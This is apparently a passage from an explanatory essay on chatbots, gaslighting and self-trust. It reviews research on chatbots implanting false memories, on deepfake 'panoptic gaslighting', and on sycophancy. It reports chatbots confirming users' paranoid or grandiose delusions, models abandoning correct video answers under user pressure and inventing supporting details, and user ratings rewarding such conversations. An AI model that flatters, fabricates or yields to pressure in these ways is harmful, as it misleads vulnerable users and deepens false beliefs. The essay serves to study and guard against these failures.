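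None of these figures measures self-doubt. Sharma and colleagues define the harm by its outcome, not by any loss of ability, so a woman who came to distrust her memory while her other beliefs stayed accurate wouldn't count. Their reliance category is closer, since they think heavy reliance can be a sign of reduced trust in one's own judgement. In severe cases, users asked for instructions before almost everything they did, even whether to shower or eat first, and said they couldn't organize their thoughts alone. But people who already felt this way may turn to a chatbot for help, and ratings of single conversations can't show whether the feeling or the chatbot use came first.

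Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them, regretted it immediately, and said they should have listened to their intuition. They had set their judgement aside for a while, as anyone who follows bad advice does, but they still trusted it enough to see the mistake.

### False memories and forged recordings

Experiments with chatbots and eyewitnesses found larger effects, but on memory rather than self-trust. For *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Samantha Chan and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a robbery. One group then answered questions on a form, another answered a chatbot with a fixed script, a third talked to a chatbot that ran on a language model, and a control group had no interview. Five of the 25 questions were misleading, and the language model confirmed people's wrong answers and elaborated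 on them.

People who had talked to the language model formed more than three times as many false memories as the control group, and 1.7 times as many as those who had filled in the form. A week later they had as many false memories as before, and were still more confident in them than the control group was in its own. In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues described a later experiment with 180 people, in which discussing an article with a misleading chatbot caused more false memories than reading a misleading summary of it.

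These people became confident of something false, which is nearly the opposite of what happens to Paula. They resemble Nora when she believes Dan's lie that he has paid the rent. False memories could still lead to self-doubt. If someone later showed a witness the video, she would learn that she had misremembered, and she might blame her memory rather than the interview.

In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022), the philosophers Regina Rini and Leah Cohen worry about a more direct attack, which they call "panoptic gaslighting". It uses deepfakes, which are recordings that software has altered to show events that never happened. Someone systematically alters many recordings of one person's life until she can no longer trust her memory. Suppose Nora has years of family videos on a shared account. If Dan changed details such as what she said at a birthday party and which guests were there, her memory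 would conflict with the videos again and again.

One of the best defences against gaslighting is a record that doesn't depend on the victim's memory, and deepfakes would let a gaslighter forge one. The forgery would give the victim the same kind of false evidence as Paula's empty purse, but about any day that someone had filmed. Because deepfakes exist, Dan could also dismiss a real recording as fake, which takes no technical skill.

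Rini and Cohen foresee panoptic gaslighting as a possibility but have not documented anyone doing it. Dan would need access to most of Nora's recordings, and a single guest who kept an unaltered copy could expose him. Old friends with their own photographs are therefore a valuable protection, and anyone planning such a campaign would have a reason to isolate the victim first.

### Flattery

Chatbots more often seem to make the opposite mistake of agreeing with users who are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. It arises partly because companies train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people like agreement. Sharma and colleagues examined 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for false belief. The most common cause was flattering confirmation of what the user already thought, and outright invention was rare.

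In some of the worst conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were following them. When they asked whether they were crazy, Claude said they weren't, and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that they were being followed. Other users came to believe they were prophets or gods. Most of these conversations escalated, because the user built on each confirmation and then asked for another.

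The philosopher Lucy Osler examines such cases in *Hallucinating with AI* (2026). In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told his chatbot companion, Sarai, that he was an assassin, and it answered that it was impressed. Osler thinks a chatbot can do more than supply false information, because it also acts as a partner that seems to share the user's reality and helps to sustain it. In *Technological folie à deux* (2025), Sebastian Dohnány and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which a chatbot's tendency to agree and a vulnerable person's unusual beliefs strengthen each other. (*Folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share.)

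A calculation shows how this could happen to someone who reasons well. A man thinks there is a 10 percent chance that his colleagues are plotting against him. He assumes that a chatbot would agree with him 90 percent of the time if he were right and 20 percent of the time if he were wrong, and he treats its replies as independent. On those assumptions, he should be 91 percent sure of the plot after it has agreed three times. But if the chatbot would have agreed 90 percent of the time whether or not he was right, its replies gave him no evidence of a plot, and he should still think the chance is 10 percent.

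He is much safer if he suspects flattery from the start. If he thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the chatbot agrees 90 percent of the time regardless of the truth, his confidence in the plot never rises above 27 percent, however often it agrees. Paula's self-doubt was limited in a similar way as long as she kept in mind that Gregory might be lying. Kartik Chandra and colleagues are less optimistic. In their 2026 paper, *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, they argue that this spiraling can happen even to people who update their beliefs perfectly.

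Flattery makes a person overconfident, but like gaslighting, it can cut her off from correction. Gregory isolates Paula from correction by making her distrust herself. A chatbot that confirms a man's suspicions makes him distrust everyone else, including the friend who would tell him that what he noticed was only a glitch. Someone on the Reddit forum described a mother who had grown so used to ChatGPT's approval that she became hostile when people disagreed with her.

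Flattery can also lead people to see gaslighting where there isn't any. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude, having heard only one side, confidently described users' partners as abusive, narcissistic or "gaslighting", and told users to leave them. If Nora described Sunday's conversation to a chatbot, it might tell her that Dan was gaslighting her, and she would be right to take that seriously. But Dan could describe the same conversation and be told that Nora was controlling. One Reddit user suggested showing people this by giving ChatGPT the opposite opinion and letting it agree with that too.

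### Models that give way

A chatbot that agrees too easily is also an unreliable source. In *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that answer questions about videos keep to a correct answer when a user denies it. They chose 1,013 questions with clear answers, such as how many objects appear or in what order someone draws a picture. After each answer, they told the model that it was wrong and proposed a false alternative. Sometimes they simply denied the answer, sometimes claimed to be experts, and sometimes expressed anger or disappointment.

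Google's Gemini-3-Pro answered 69 percent of the questions correctly at first and 31 percent after the user's denial. Qwen3-VL, a large open model, fell from 64 to 18 percent, and from 72 to 6 percent on multiple-choice questions. That 6 percent is worse than guessing among four options, because the model had adopted the false answer the user proposed. LongVU, a much smaller model, started at 53 percent but fell only to 38 percent, above both of the others, so a larger or initially more accurate model is not always better at keeping to correct answers.

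The models often invented details to support the new answer, describing movements or objects that weren't in the video. Some of the students whom Kassin and Kiechel accused of pressing a forbidden key also invented details when explaining how they had hit it. But Tang and colleagues measured only the models' answers, so their results don't show that a model has anything like self-trust to lose. They use "gaslighting" here to describe a kind of pressure from the user, not its effect on a mind.

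The results matter for people who use a chatbot to check their memory. Suppose Nora and Dan upload a video of Sunday's dinner and ask what Dan said about the rent. If the model agrees with whoever spoke last, Dan can get it to support him by denying its answer firmly enough. Nora might then mistake the changed answer for independent confirmation of Dan's account.

Instructions can help models keep their correct answers after a denial. When Tang and colleagues told the models beforehand to base their answers on what was visible in the video, the share of correct answers that Gemini-3-Pro gave up fell from 55 to 9 percent. For Qwen3-VL, it fell only from 72 to 64 percent. These figures come from single runs, and another language model graded the answers to the open questions.

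Making models stubborn instead would be a mistake. ChatGPT wouldn't accept accurate correction from the user who needed Gemini's help. A good system would change its answer when a user gives it a reason, such as the minute at which something happens in the video, and keep its answer when she only repeats herself or gets angry. No fixed level of stubbornness can do this, because a model that is harder to talk out of a right answer is also harder to talk out of a wrong one.

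### What developers say they want

Anthropic addresses these dangers in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character it wants its chatbot to have. The document says Claude should protect users' epistemic autonomy, meaning their ability to reach conclusions through their own reasoning. Claude should influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and should encourage independent thinking. The constitution gives scale as a reason for extra care, because a system that talks with so many people could affect a whole society by nudging each of them slightly. It also suggests testing for manipulation by asking whether Claude would be uncomfortable telling the user how it was trying to influence her, as Gregory would have been.

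In the constitution, Askell and colleagues accept reliance on an AI if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, a person who asks for code may not want to learn programming. But someone who can't decide whether to shower without asking a chatbot would probably not endorse relying on it that much.

OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which it describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour. One of its principles is "Seek the truth together", by which OpenAI means that models should help users make their own best decisions and shouldn't steer them towards an agenda.

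These documents state what the companies want, but users may get something different. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany thinks the constitution avoids hard questions about what should happen when Claude's loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with its commitment to being a source people can trust. Such a conflict could arise if a user asked whether Anthropic had misled the public. Most of the constitution's advice concerns the user's interests, and a company's interests could differ from them even if nobody planned to deceive the user.

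Commercial pressure may work against these aims too. Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users gave better ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, including those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average only when there were signs of actual harm involving actions or value judgements, which users often regretted. A company that trained a model to get as many thumbs up as possible would therefore reward conversations that its own rules discourage.

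Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training in place of human raters. This one had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts that invited bad replies, choosing the answers it scored highest didn't much change how often harmful ones appeared. Training a model to be honest in general evidently doesn't guarantee that it will respect people's judgement.

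### Correcting a user without attacking her

A chatbot that never corrected anyone would be useless, including to the man who suspects his colleagues. Noshin and Sultana suggest that when a user challenges a chatbot's claim, it should first check the claim, for example by searching the web. If the check contradicts the claim, the chatbot should acknowledge the error, and if the check supports it, the chatbot should give the user the evidence. It should never use phrases such as "you misunderstood".

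A good reply to Nora would confirm that the earlier answer was 30 days, correct it to 60, and cite the clause in her agreement so that she can check it. If the model no longer had access to the morning's messages, the reply should include that fact and suggest that she scroll up. Either way, the reply would correct her false belief about her notice period without making her doubt her own reading. Dan corrected her in the same way in the honest version of their argument, when he showed her the message about payday.

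Kirk-Giannini advises people to ask whether they are in a position to know better, and this applies even more strongly to a chatbot. It has the text of the conversation and perhaps some documents, but it wasn't at the dinner and can't observe how Nora behaves from day to day. It may have good grounds for saying that a date is wrong, but it will rarely have enough evidence to say that her memory is failing, and a single wrong date isn't enough.

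However, a complete ban on questioning a user's judgement would go too far. Aisha, the pilot at risk of hypoxia, needs to hear that she may be reasoning badly, and so does someone who is about to stop taking medication because a chatbot has praised his spiritual awakening. In the neutral reply to a scenario like the second one, used by Shi and colleagues, the chatbot acknowledged why the search for meaning might feel important, explained that stopping medication can be risky, and urged the user to talk to a doctor, who could examine him. It did not tell him that his mind was unsound.

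The same approach would help the users who asked Claude whether they were crazy. A chatbot can't tell from a few messages whether someone is ill, so it shouldn't answer yes or no. It can say that a phone glitch has many ordinary causes and doesn't show that anyone is watching. It can also ask who else has seen what the user describes, and encourage her to talk to a friend or a doctor who can look into it with her.
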